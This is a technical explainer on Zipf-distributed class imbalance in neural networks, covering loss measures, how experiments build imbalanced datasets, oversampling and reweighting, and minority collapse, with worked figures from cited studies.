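# Zipf-distributed class imbalance and how neural networks learn common and rare classes

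## Zipf-distributed classes and how to measure rare-class performance

A dataset has class imbalance when some categories have many more examples than others. Uncurated data is usually imbalanced. A large collection of wildlife photographs contains thousands of pictures of common species and a handful of each rare one. In English text, "the" appears in almost every sentence, while many words appear only once in a whole book. Neural networks trained on such data usually do better on the common categories than on the rare ones. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether anything needs correcting, partly because they measure performance in different ways.

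### Classifiers, loss and training

A classifier assigns an input to one of K categories, or classes. A neural-network classifier first computes one number per class, the class's score (or logit), and then converts the scores z_1, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

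Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of error. For an example whose correct class is y, it equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to y. With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 when p_y is 1, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5 and 4.61 when p_y is 0.01. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.91 on every example.

Training lowers the average of this loss over the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the average loss would change with each of the network's parameters, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples. Each example pushes the score of its own class up and the scores of all other classes down. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, a class with 13 examples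 therefore gets 13 upward pushes per pass through the data and almost 100,000 downward ones, most of them tiny.

Test loss is the same average over examples that the network did not train on. The distinction matters more for rare classes, because a large network can memorise their few examples. Its training loss on those classes may then be close to zero while its test loss stays high.

Language models are classifiers too. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *InfoEntropy Loss to Mitigate Bias of Learning Difficulties for Generative Language Models* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the training loss in the form above, as a softmax over the vocabulary followed by the negative log of the probability of the token that actually came next. *Finding the Optimal Vocabulary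 Size for Neural Machine Translation* (Gowda and May, 2020) similarly divides a translation system into a part that summarises the text so far and a classifier that picks the next token.

The number of classes is very large. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000. Unlike image classification, next-token prediction often has more than one correct answer. Su and colleagues point out that many next words are equally valid after "I like playing", so even a perfect model has a positive loss. A high loss on a rare token therefore does not by itself show that the model failed to learn it.

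### Zipf's law

Rank the words of a large text from most to least common, and the frequency of the kth word is roughly proportional to 1/k. This regularity bears the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s, although Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published it in 1916. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for a little over 3.5%. For classes in general, the law reads:

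π_k = k^(−s) / H, with H = 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + … + K^(−s)

Here π_k is the class frequency, the share of examples that belong to the kth most common class. The Zipf exponent s sets how steeply frequencies fall from common to rare classes. All classes are equally common when s = 0, and s = 1 gives the classic Zipf's law. H is the sum that makes the frequencies add up to one.

Take 1,000 classes, s = 1 and 100,000 examples. H is about 7.49, so the top class has about 13,360 examples and the last has about 13. The top ten classes hold 39% of the data and the last 500 hold about 9%. Other exponents give very different datasets of the same size:

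| Exponent s | Examples in largest class | Examples in smallest class | Share held by top ten classes | Share held by last 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1,618 | 51 | 8% | 30% |
| 1 | 13,360 | 13 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 60,830 | under 1 | 94% | 0.06% |

At s = 2, a model that has learned the ten most common classes has covered nearly all the data. At s = 0.5, no class is very rare. Under the classic law (s = 1), class sizes differ by a factor of 1,000, yet the 990 classes outside the top ten together hold 61% of the examples, and none of them has more than about 1.2%. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, call this heavy-tailed class imbalance, meaning that individually rare classes together make up a large share of the data. The effect is stronger with a larger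 vocabulary. With 50,000 classes and s = 1, the classes below rank 100 hold about 54% of the data, though each has less than 0.09%.

Kunstner and colleagues contrast this with a two-class problem split 99:1. Suppose a model ignores its input and always gives the common class a probability of 99%. It is right 99% of the time and its average loss is only 0.056 nats, so its complete failure on the rare class has little effect on either measure. Standard image benchmarks, by contrast, are more balanced than a Zipf distribution. MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs of objects) have roughly equal numbers of examples per class by design, so both are near s = 0.

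Real text follows Zipf's law only approximately. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, compared the law with a large web corpus, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They found it a reasonable fit both for overall word frequencies and for the frequencies of the words that follow a given word. Tokenizers do not remove the skew. Many use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law as the merges accumulate. They also note that the law fits worst at the two extremes, where the few most common words are often more frequent than it predicts and words that occur only once break the smooth curve.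 Figures for the rare tail that are computed from the formula are therefore estimates.

### Head, tail and the size of the imbalance

Researchers call the most common classes the head and the least common the tail. No standard boundary separates them, so results on "tail classes" from two studies may concern quite different classes.

The usual one-number summary is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which is 1,000 in the example above. Gowda and May instead use the share of the data that would have to change class to make all classes equal in size, ½ Σ |π_k − 1/K|, which is about 0.60 in the example.

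Neither number measures how heavy the tail is. A two-class problem split 99:1 and a Zipf distribution over 99 classes with s = 1 both have an imbalance ratio of 99 and score 0.49 on Gowda and May's measure, but the largest class holds 99% of the data in the first and 19% in the second. The share of data in classes below a chosen rank measures the tail directly. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) compute this share for rare tokens by dividing the tail's part of the sum H by the whole.

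### Two test losses

Let ℓ_k be the average test loss on class k. There are two natural ways to combine these into one figure:

- Frequency-weighted test loss = π_1 ℓ_1 + π_2 ℓ_2 + … + π_K ℓ_K
- Class-balanced test loss = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_K) / K

The average loss on a test set from the same source as the training data is already frequency-weighted, and ordinary training aims to lower it. *Adam's Law* (2026) notes that a low average does not guarantee accuracy on each individual token. Class-balanced loss counts every class equally. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define the corresponding measure for errors in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*. This measure divides each mistake by the frequency of the true class, so in the 1,000-class example a mistake on the last class counts 1,000 times as much as one on the first.

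In that example, the last 500 classes get 9% of the total weight in the frequency-weighted loss and 50% in the class-balanced loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 nat on each of the first 500 classes and 6 nats on each of the last 500. Its frequency-weighted loss is 1.46 nats, which looks good despite the high loss on the last 500 classes. Its class-balanced loss is 3.5 nats, which reflects that poor performance much more clearly.

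The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model that ignores its input and gives every class a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of 6.91 on both measures. If it learns the true class frequencies and outputs those instead, its frequency-weighted loss falls to 5.19, but its class-balanced loss rises to 7.93.

The same divergence occurs in real language models. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) enlarged a model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while holding the training data fixed. Overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.183 to 13.399.

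Whether to weight classes by frequency or equally depends on the use. Cortes and colleagues have in mind medical diagnosis and fraud detection, where the rare class may matter most. The case for frequency weighting is stronger for a general language model, because Chung and Kim found that the 2,500 most frequent words cover roughly 75% of the tokens in common benchmarks. Loss on rare classes is also hard to estimate. A test set of 10,000 examples from the 1,000-class source would contain, on average, only one or two examples of the rarest class, which is far too few. Class-balanced results usually come from test sets with equal numbers of examples per class.

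### Results by group

A single average hides the trade-off between common and rare classes, so many studies also report results for groups of classes. The standard grouping in image recognition comes from *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019). Liu, Miao and colleagues call a class many-shot if it has more than 100 training images, medium-shot if it has 20 to 100 and few-shot if it has fewer than 20, and they measure accuracy in each group on a balanced test set.

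A comparison in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) illustrates the benefit of reporting accuracy separately for common and rare classes. Two variants of one training method, applied to an artificially imbalanced set of 100 image classes, reached nearly the same overall accuracy, 45.8% and 45.0%. The second variant was more accurate on few-shot classes (31.4% versus 18.2%) but less accurate on many-shot classes (48.7% versus 64.3%). The test set was balanced, so even an average that weighted every class equally did not show this tradeoff.

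These cut-offs are absolute counts, which is a weakness when datasets differ in size. The 1,000-class example has about 133 many-shot, 535 medium-shot and 332 few-shot classes. With ten times as many examples in the same proportions, every class would be many-shot.

Work on language models more often groups classes by their share of the data. Kunstner and colleagues sort the classes by frequency and cut the list into ten groups, each with about a tenth of the examples. The plain average of the ten group losses is then approximately the frequency-weighted loss, so it is easy to see which groups keep the total high. The groups contain very unequal numbers of classes. In the 1,000-class example, the most common class alone makes up more than a tenth of the data, while the last tenth contains about 527 classes.

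Su and colleagues divided tokens by frequency into three unequal slices and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on each slice for LLaMA, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Perplexity was about 4 for the most common tokens (80% of the text), about 14 for the next most common (15%), and about 16 for the rest.

Accuracy within a class is also incomplete, because it measures recall (the share of the class's true examples that the model labels correctly) but not precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right). In Gowda and May's translation models, rarer tokens had lower recall, but where the imbalance was large they had higher precision. A model that seldom predicts a rare class tends to be right when it does. Predicting the class more often can raise recall, but with some loss of precision and of accuracy on common classes.

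### Four views

Many image-recognition researchers, including Cortes and colleagues, hold that ordinary training neglects rare classes and that the data or the loss should be rebalanced to favour them. Kunstner and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the optimiser, because plain gradient descent makes slow progress on rare classes while Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, does not. Others treat rare-class loss as a predictable result of the number of examples in a class and the size of the model. Still others argue that skewed data can help a network learn, at least on some tasks and by some measures.

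## How experiments build imbalanced training sets

In natural datasets, common and rare classes differ in more than frequency, which makes it hard to tell these four views apart. Researchers therefore build training sets with class frequencies they control. They remove examples from a balanced dataset, add new rare classes, assign arbitrary labels, draw examples from a Zipf distribution during training, or split the same text into different tokens.

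### Removing examples from a balanced dataset

Kunstner and colleagues made Heavy-Tailed ImageNet by discarding most of ImageNet. They ranked its 1,000 classes by size and kept 1,300/k images of the kth class, rounded up. The first class keeps 1,300 images, the second 650, the tenth 130 and the last 2. The whole dataset has 10,217 images. Rounding up makes the rare classes slightly larger than they would be in an exact Zipf distribution. The last 351 classes all have two images, so the imbalance ratio is 650 instead of 1,000.

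Their control is a uniform subset with 10 images of every class, or 10,000 in all. If a network trains well on the uniform subset and badly on the skewed one, the small size of the dataset cannot be the reason. The two sets have the same total size, but 856 classes have fewer images in the skewed set than in the control, and 129 have more.

Most research on long-tailed image recognition uses class sizes that shrink exponentially rather than following a Zipf distribution. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, divided equally among 10 and 100 classes, and their long-tailed versions are known as CIFAR-LT. *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* (2022) gives the size of class i in these versions as n_i = nμ^i, where n is the size of the largest class and μ is a number below one. For CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, μ is about 0.955, so each class is about 4.5%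 smaller than the one before, and sizes fall from 500 to 5.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, also use step imbalance, in which all common classes have one size and all rare classes another. By default, half of their classes are rare. The three shapes have very different tails, even with the same number of classes (100), the same total (10,000 examples) and the same imbalance ratio (100):

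| Shape | Largest class | Smallest class | Share held by top ten classes | Share held by last 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf, s = 1 | 1,928 | 19 | 56% | 13% |
| Exponential | 459 | 5 | 38% | 9% |
| Step, half the classes rare | 198 | 2 | 20% | 1% |

Under Zipf's law with s = 1, class size halves each time the rank doubles, so the largest of the 50 rarest classes is at most twice the size of the smallest. In the exponential version, class size halves every 15 classes, and the largest of the 50 rarest is about ten times the size of the smallest. The step version resembles the two-class 99:1 split, because its rare classes together hold only 1% of the data. Results from CIFAR-LT or step imbalance therefore may not carry over to heavy-tailed data such as text.

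*Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (Lin and Yuan, 2025) describes ImageNet-LT as a truncated version of ImageNet. The dataset's class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of classes with more than x examples is proportional to x^(−a). The kth largest class then has a size proportional to k^(−1/a), so a = 1 corresponds to a Zipf exponent of s = 1, and a = 2 to s = 0.5. Truncation bends the curve at both ends, so the actual class counts describe the dataset better than the label "Pareto" does.

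The iNaturalist 2018 dataset is already imbalanced. According to Cao and colleagues, it has 437,513 training photographs in 8,142 classes, about 54 per class on average, and a balanced validation set. It is more realistic than the artificially imbalanced sets, but experimenters cannot choose which species are rare.

### Adding new rare classes

Discarding images leaves little data, so Kunstner and colleagues also built a training set by adding images. They started with 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, about 5,000 for each of the ten digits. They then copied images from this set and drew a small barcode, representing a 10-bit number, in one corner of each copy. Each copy's label combines the digit and the barcode, so a 7 with barcode 12 and a 7 with barcode 13 belong to different classes.

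Combining ten digits with 1,024 barcodes makes 10,240 new classes. With five images each, they contain 51,200 images, slightly more than the 50,000 in the ten original classes. The combined set has 101,200 images in 10,250 classes. Each original class is about 1,000 times as large as each new one. This step imbalance has a heavy tail because the rare new classes vastly outnumber the common ones and together hold about half the data.

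Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on the barcoded images alone to check whether reading barcodes is harder than reading digits. Both gradient descent and Adam reached negligible error within 200 steps, so neither the barcodes nor the five-image classes are hard to fit by themselves. Each rare class has only five images, but each of the ten barcode bits is switched on in 25,600 images, and each digit appears in thousands. The network can therefore learn the parts of a rare class from other rare classes, which may not be possible for a rare animal or an unusual word.

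### Assigning arbitrary labels

A third recipe makes the labels meaningless so that classes don't differ in difficulty. Kunstner and colleagues create one class with 2^m examples, two classes with 2^(m−1) examples, four with 2^(m−2), and so on, down to 2^(m−1) classes with two examples each. With m = 3, this gives one class of eight examples, two of four and four of two. Each group has the same total number of examples, and the size of the k-th largest class is roughly proportional to 1/k.

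The larger version uses m = 11, which makes 11 groups of 2,048 examples, or 22,528 in all. This recipe produces 2,047 classes, but Kunstner and colleagues report 4,095. Adding a group of 2,048 classes with one example each would account for the difference but raise the total to 24,576 examples. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which version the code produces.

Each input is a list of 24,576 random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the label. Because there are more numbers per input than examples, even a linear model can memorise every label. But no model can do better on new examples than predicting the class frequencies, so only the training loss is informative.

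The range of the random inputs also matters. Inputs between 0 and 1 point in broadly similar directions (the cosine of the angle between two of them is about 0.75), so learning one example affects the scores of the others. Random inputs centred on zero are nearly perpendicular. Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent no longer lags on rare classes with these inputs, so skewed labels alone are not enough to reproduce the problem.

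### Drawing from a Zipf distribution during training

An experimenter can choose a class at random for each training example, picking class k with probability π_k, instead of fixing a dataset in advance. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. To get a longer tail, they rotated the characters by quarter turns and flipped them, counting each version as a new class, which produced 12,800 training classes. Some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip, so a few nearly identical images have different labels.

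Chan and colleagues varied the Zipf exponent, s, from 0 upwards. At s = 1, the ten most common classes make up 29% of the draws, while the least common class appears about once in 128,000 draws. Each training sequence gives the network eight labelled images and a ninth to label. In 90% of the sequences, the ninth image's class also appears three times among the first eight, so the network can label it using either its parameters (in-weights learning) or the examples in the sequence (in-context learning).

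To test in-weights learning, Chan and colleagues leave the correct class out of the first eight images. They report results for the ten most common classes separately from the "rare" classes, which run from rank 11 to rank 12,800. The most common class in this rare group is more than 1,000 times as frequent as the least common. To test in-context learning, they use characters that the network never saw in training and assign them labels at random.

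Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same idea to subtasks instead of classes. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own randomly chosen set of three task bits, and the correct answer is whether their sum is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with s = 1.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the data and the rarest about 0.006%.

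This design gives every subtask the same form and nearly the same difficulty, and unlike arbitrary labels, it has a rule that applies to new examples. However, only the inputs are skewed, and the two output classes, odd and even, are equally common. A finding about rare subtasks may therefore not apply to rare output classes, each of which has its own score and weights in the last layer. The same procedure suits invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, because the experimenter can give every fact the same form and vary only how often it appears.

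### Changing the tokeniser

A language model's classes are its tokens, so researchers can change the class distribution without changing the text. Chung and Kim did this by enlarging the vocabulary. Their smallest vocabulary, of 24,000 tokens, already had single tokens for nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words, so enlarging it mostly added rare tokens and moved the distribution further from uniform.

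The average loss per token is not comparable across vocabularies, because one tokenizer may keep a word whole while another splits it into three pieces. Chung and Kim therefore add up the losses on each word's pieces and compare whole words. A larger vocabulary makes the text more skewed, but it also makes it more compact. Their estimate of the compressed size of a 46-billion-byte corpus fell from 10.74 to 10.16 billion bytes as the vocabulary grew, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

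*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) uses the human genome, where the skew depends heavily on how many letters make up each token. With one letter per token, the vocabulary has only five entries (the four letters and a symbol for unknown positions), and the four letters are almost equally common. Blocks of four letters give a vocabulary of 257, and blocks of six give 4,097, with frequencies closer to Zipf's law.

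Longer blocks also reduce the number of tokens in the same genome, from 2.7 billion with single letters to 0.45 billion with six-letter blocks, so one pass at a fixed batch size takes about a sixth as many steps. The prediction task changes too. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters has a loss of 1.39 nats per single letter and 8.32 nats per six-letter block. Zhang and colleagues compare Adam with SGD separately for each tokenizer, so they don't compare these losses directly. But if the gap between the optimisers varies by tokenizer, the cause could be the skew, the number of classes or the number of steps.

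### Choices that affect what a result means

In CIFAR-LT, a higher imbalance ratio also means less data, because the largest class stays at its original size while the others shrink. CIFAR-100-LT has about 19,600 images at a ratio of 10, 10,900 at 100 and 9,500 at 200. The accuracy of Lin and Yuan's method drops from 62.6% at a ratio of 10 to 46.7% at 200, but some of that drop may come from having about half as many images. Comparing against a balanced set of the same total size would help separate the effect of imbalance from that of dataset size.

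Holding the total fixed also has a drawback, since every example taken from a rare class goes to a common one. The experimenter can instead keep the rare classes unchanged and add common ones, as in the comparison between barcoded MNIST and its barcode-only control. Each rare class has five images in both sets, so any difference in how fast the network learns these classes must come from adding the ordinary digits.

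A class can be rare because it has few distinct examples or because its examples seldom appear during training. In Heavy-Tailed ImageNet, a rare class has two photographs, and both appear in every pass through the data. In the Omniglot experiments, a rare character can have as many different drawings as a common one, but its drawings appear less often. The first design encourages memorisation, while the second mainly limits how many updates the class receives.

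Michaud and colleagues use both designs. In some runs they generate 20,000 fresh examples at every step, so the network trains on a rare subtask less often but does not repeat the same few examples. In others they reuse a fixed training set of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Training a language model on its text only once is closer to the first design.

If rare classes are also harder or easier to learn than common ones, frequency alone does not explain a difference in loss between them. CIFAR-LT sets class sizes by class index, which is alphabetical in CIFAR-10, so airplanes are always the most common class and trucks the rarest. Repeating the experiment with shuffled orders would average out differences in difficulty. Heavy-Tailed ImageNet also uses a fixed order, but ImageNet's classes are so close in size that this order probably has little to do with difficulty.

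Lin and Yuan report that models trained with the margin loss of Cao and colleagues reached 55.0% accuracy on many-shot classes and 16.7% on few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT. On iNaturalist 2018, the figures were 65.1% and 61.7%. The gap was 38.3 percentage points on the first dataset and 3.4 on the second, so the number of training examples cannot be the only factor that affects a class's accuracy.

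A rule such as "round up" guarantees every class some examples, but random sampling does not. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that a class with frequency π_k is missing from D random draws, which is (1 − π_k)^D. In the 1,000-class example with s = 1, the rarest class is almost certain to appear in 100,000 draws. With 10,000 draws, it is missing 26% of the time, and about 92 of the 1,000 classes are missing on average. No training method can learn the missing classes from that sample, so a test that includes them measures coverage of the data as well as learning. Setting a minimum class size avoids this, but it also makes the rarest classes more common than the Zipf formula implies.

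**The test set.** Cao and colleagues removed images from CIFAR's training set but left its validation set balanced. They also removed 90% of the negative reviews from the training set of IMDB, a collection of film reviews, leaving ten positive reviews for every negative one. A network trained in the ordinary way misclassified 2.9% of positive reviews and 70.8% of negative ones. Its error was 36.8% when both classes counted equally, but it would be 9.0% on a test set with the same 10:1 skew.

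### How oversampling works

Oversampling changes how often the network sees each class without collecting new data. A common rule sets the probability P_k that the next training example comes from class k:

P_k = π_k^q / (π_1^q + π_2^q + … + π_K^q)

Classes appear at their natural frequencies when q = 1 and with equal probability when q = 0. Setting q = 1/2 is a compromise known as square-root sampling. The program picks a class with probability P_k and then picks one of its examples at random. Alternatively, it can give each example a sampling weight of n_k^(q−1), where n_k is the number of examples in its class. The resampling baseline of Cao and colleagues uses q = 0, which gives weights of 1/n_k.

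If the original data follow Zipf's law with exponent s, the sampled classes follow it with exponent q × s. Square-root sampling therefore turns s = 1 into s = 0.5. The table shows the effect on the 1,000-class example, with 100,000 draws per epoch (one pass's worth of training):

| q | Draws from largest class | Times each of its images appears | Draws from smallest class | Times each of its images appears |
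|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,360 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1,618 | 0.12 | 51 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0075 | 100 | 7.5 |

With q = 0, each of the 13 images in the smallest class appears about 750 times over 100 epochs, instead of 100 times. The extra draws replace draws from the common classes, so about 47% of the images in the largest class never appear. These figures are averages because the draws are random. An experiment that compares q = 0 with q = 1 at a fixed number of steps therefore changes both how often the network sees the rare images and how many distinct images of the common classes it sees.

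The alternative keeps every common image and repeats the rare ones until all classes are as large as the largest. An epoch would then need 13.4 million draws, 134 times as many as before, and each image in the smallest class would appear 1,000 times per epoch. This preserves the variety of the common classes but requires much more computation.

Loss reweighting multiplies the loss on each example from class k by π_k^(q−1), which gives the same average gradient as sampling with that q, apart from an overall scale, without repeating examples. Kunstner and colleagues tried weights of 1/π_k and 1/√π_k, which correspond to q = 0 and q = 1/2. The two methods still differ from step to step because reweighting a rare image causes an occasional large update, whereas oversampling it causes several smaller ones. The value of q can change during training. Cao and colleagues also test a schedule that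 samples classes at their natural frequencies for most of training, then switches to balanced sampling after the last cut in the learning rate (the size of the steps).

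## The view that imbalance starves rare classes and should be corrected

Oversampling and loss reweighting shift training from common classes to rare ones. The case for them rests on evidence that ordinary training harms rare classes. Loss on these classes can rise at the start of training, and at the end the network may be unable to tell them apart.

### Common classes dominate early training

In *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (1993), Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues studied two-class problems in which one class was much larger than the other. The larger class contributed most of the gradient, so the error on the smaller class rose sharply in the first steps and then fell very slowly.

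Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this happens. Let g_c be the gradient of the common class's part of the loss and g_r the gradient of the rare class's part. A small step of gradient descent, of size η, moves the parameters by −η(g_c + g_r). The rare-class loss then changes by about

−η |g_r|² (1 + C cos α)

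where C is the length of g_c divided by the length of g_r, and α is the angle between them. The rare-class loss falls only if cos α is greater than −1/C. When the gradients are equally long, this holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. When the common class's gradient is 60 times as long, the rare-class loss rises as soon as the angle exceeds about 91 degrees. Early in training, C is roughly the imbalance ratio.

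In an experiment with a 60:1 class ratio, recall went to 100% on the common class and to zero on the rare class within the first pass through the data. Francazi and colleagues then divided each class's gradient by its length before adding the two, and the initial drop in rare-class recall disappeared. After about 200 passes, this version had overtaken the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

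The same correction failed when they estimated gradients from small random batches. At 60:1, a batch of 122 examples contains only two rare ones on average, so the direction of the rare-class gradient is mostly noise, and changing the gradient's length doesn't fix its direction. Putting equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch prevented the drop. This is an argument for oversampling over reweighting, because a larger weight on two rare examples amplifies the noise along with the signal.

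Francazi and colleagues also point out that C follows the imbalance ratio only at first. Later it depends on how hard each class is, so a correction based on class sizes may be too strong or too weak.

### Learning the class frequencies first

With many classes, the early rise comes from the classifier's biases. Most classifiers have a bias for each class, a number that they add to the class's score whatever the input. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the bias of class k is the average probability that the network gives to class k, minus π_k. Gradient descent therefore pushes the biases towards values at which the average predictions match the class frequencies.

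In the 1,000-class example with s = 1, suppose a network goes from predicting equal probabilities to predicting the class frequencies. Its loss on the most common class falls from 6.91 to 2.01 nats, while its loss on the rarest rises from 6.91 to 8.92. Loss rises on all 867 classes ranked 134th or lower, but the frequency-weighted loss still falls because those classes hold only 27% of the data.

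*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) showed why this stage comes first. The "optimal constant solution" is the best output that ignores the input, which for class labels is the list of class frequencies. The paper analysed deep linear networks (stacks of layers without nonlinear functions between them) trained on squared error. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data fastest, and a bias term strengthens the pattern that all the examples share. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, went through the same stage on tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks without bias terms can also go through it if their inputs resemble one another.

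The main tasks in that study were not imbalanced, so the stage seems to be a general feature of training. With imbalance, it hurts rare classes because the constant output gives them very low probabilities. This harm may not last, because once the network has learned the class frequencies, it can lower its loss further only by distinguishing between inputs. How soon it does so for rare classes depends partly on the optimiser.

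### Minority collapse

A network can also perform badly on rare classes at the end of training. Its last layer stores a weight vector w_k for each class k and computes the class's score as w_k · h, where h is the vector of features that the earlier layers extract from the input. If two classes have the same weight vector, they get the same score on every input, and the network can't tell them apart.

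Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that this happens to rare classes when the imbalance is severe enough. Their layer-peeled model keeps the last layer of the network and replaces everything below it with a freely chosen feature vector h_{k,i} for the ith example of class k. The model minimises the average cross-entropy loss subject to two limits:

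- (1/K) Σ_k |w_k|² ≤ E_W
- (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i |h_{k,i}|² ≤ E_H

The limits stand in for weight decay, which most training runs include as a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Without some limit, making the vectors longer could always reduce the loss.

When all K classes are the same size, the best solution gives all examples of a class the same features, and the weight vectors of any two classes form the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(K−1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. Fang and colleagues then made some classes R times as large as the others. As R grew, the angle between rare-class vectors shrank, and in their numerical solutions it reached zero at a finite R. They call this minority collapse, but their proof covers only the limit in which R goes to infinity.

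The collapse follows from the limits on vector length. Separating two common classes reduces the loss on more examples than separating two rare ones does. When the limits are tight and R is large, the lowest average loss therefore comes from using the available length on the common classes.

Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks trained on ten-class image datasets. The rare-class vectors became parallel at high ratios, and stronger weight decay lowered the ratio at which this happened. In a ResNet-18 network trained with seven common classes, it happened at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Those ratios leave one or two images per rare class, which is far more extreme than most imbalanced datasets.

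**The threshold.** Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived an exact threshold for a version of the model with non-negative features. They replaced the two limits with penalties of strength λ_W on the weights and λ_H on the features. A class collapses if its number of examples n_k satisfies

n_k ≤ N² λ_W λ_H K/(K−1)

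where N is the total number of examples. The formula applies to any set of class sizes, including a Zipf distribution. In the 1,000-class example, with λ_W = 0.0001 and λ_H = 0.00001, the threshold is about 10 examples, and no class collapses because the smallest has 13. With λ_H ten times as large, the threshold is about 100, and the last 867 classes all collapse.

Hong and Ling (2023) found a threshold of similar form in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, without requiring non-negative features. In their model without biases, rare classes of size n_B collapse when the penalty strength exceeds √n_B/N. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to contrastive learning, which trains features by pulling similar examples together and pushing others apart. The paper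 proves that collapse occurs once the largest class's share of the data passes a threshold, though collapse may also occur below that threshold.

These formulas do not apply directly to real networks. Ordinary training penalises the parameters that produce the features, not the features themselves, so λ_H has no exact counterpart. Dang and colleagues also assume at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Language models usually have far more tokens than feature dimensions, a case the analysis does not cover.

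**The reply.** Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, showed that collapse depends on regularisation, the general name for penalties such as weight decay. With vanishing regularisation and half the classes rare, they derived the cosine of the angle between two rare-class vectors in the best solution:

(R − 7) / (R − 7 + 2K(2 + √((R + 1)/2)))

This is below 1 for every finite R, so the vectors move closer together as R grows but never coincide. With ten classes, the angle between them is about 70 degrees at a ratio of 100, 48 degrees at 1,000 and 29 degrees at 10,000. A small enough positive penalty also rules out collapse at any given finite ratio.

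They inferred from Fang and colleagues' experiments that collapse needed an imbalance ratio above 1,000 at the common weight decay setting of 0.0005, and about 100 when weight decay was ten times as strong. They trained their own networks at ratios of up to 100 with the weaker setting, and these networks correctly classified every training image from the rare classes, which is impossible after collapse.

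Those networks still did very badly on new images of rare classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with five common classes, five rare ones and the same total of 25,250 training images at each ratio:

| Imbalance ratio | Images per rare class (approx.) | Test error, common classes | Test error, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 842 | 11.3% | 41.1% |
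| 10 | 459 | 10.6% | 58.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 9.7% | 98.1% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give a 90% error, so at a ratio of 100 the network was mostly assigning rare images to common classes. A network can therefore fail on rare classes without minority collapse. The error on rare classes also depends on the task. At the same ratio, it was 28.6% on FashionMNIST and 6.2% on MNIST.

### Too many common examples or too few rare ones

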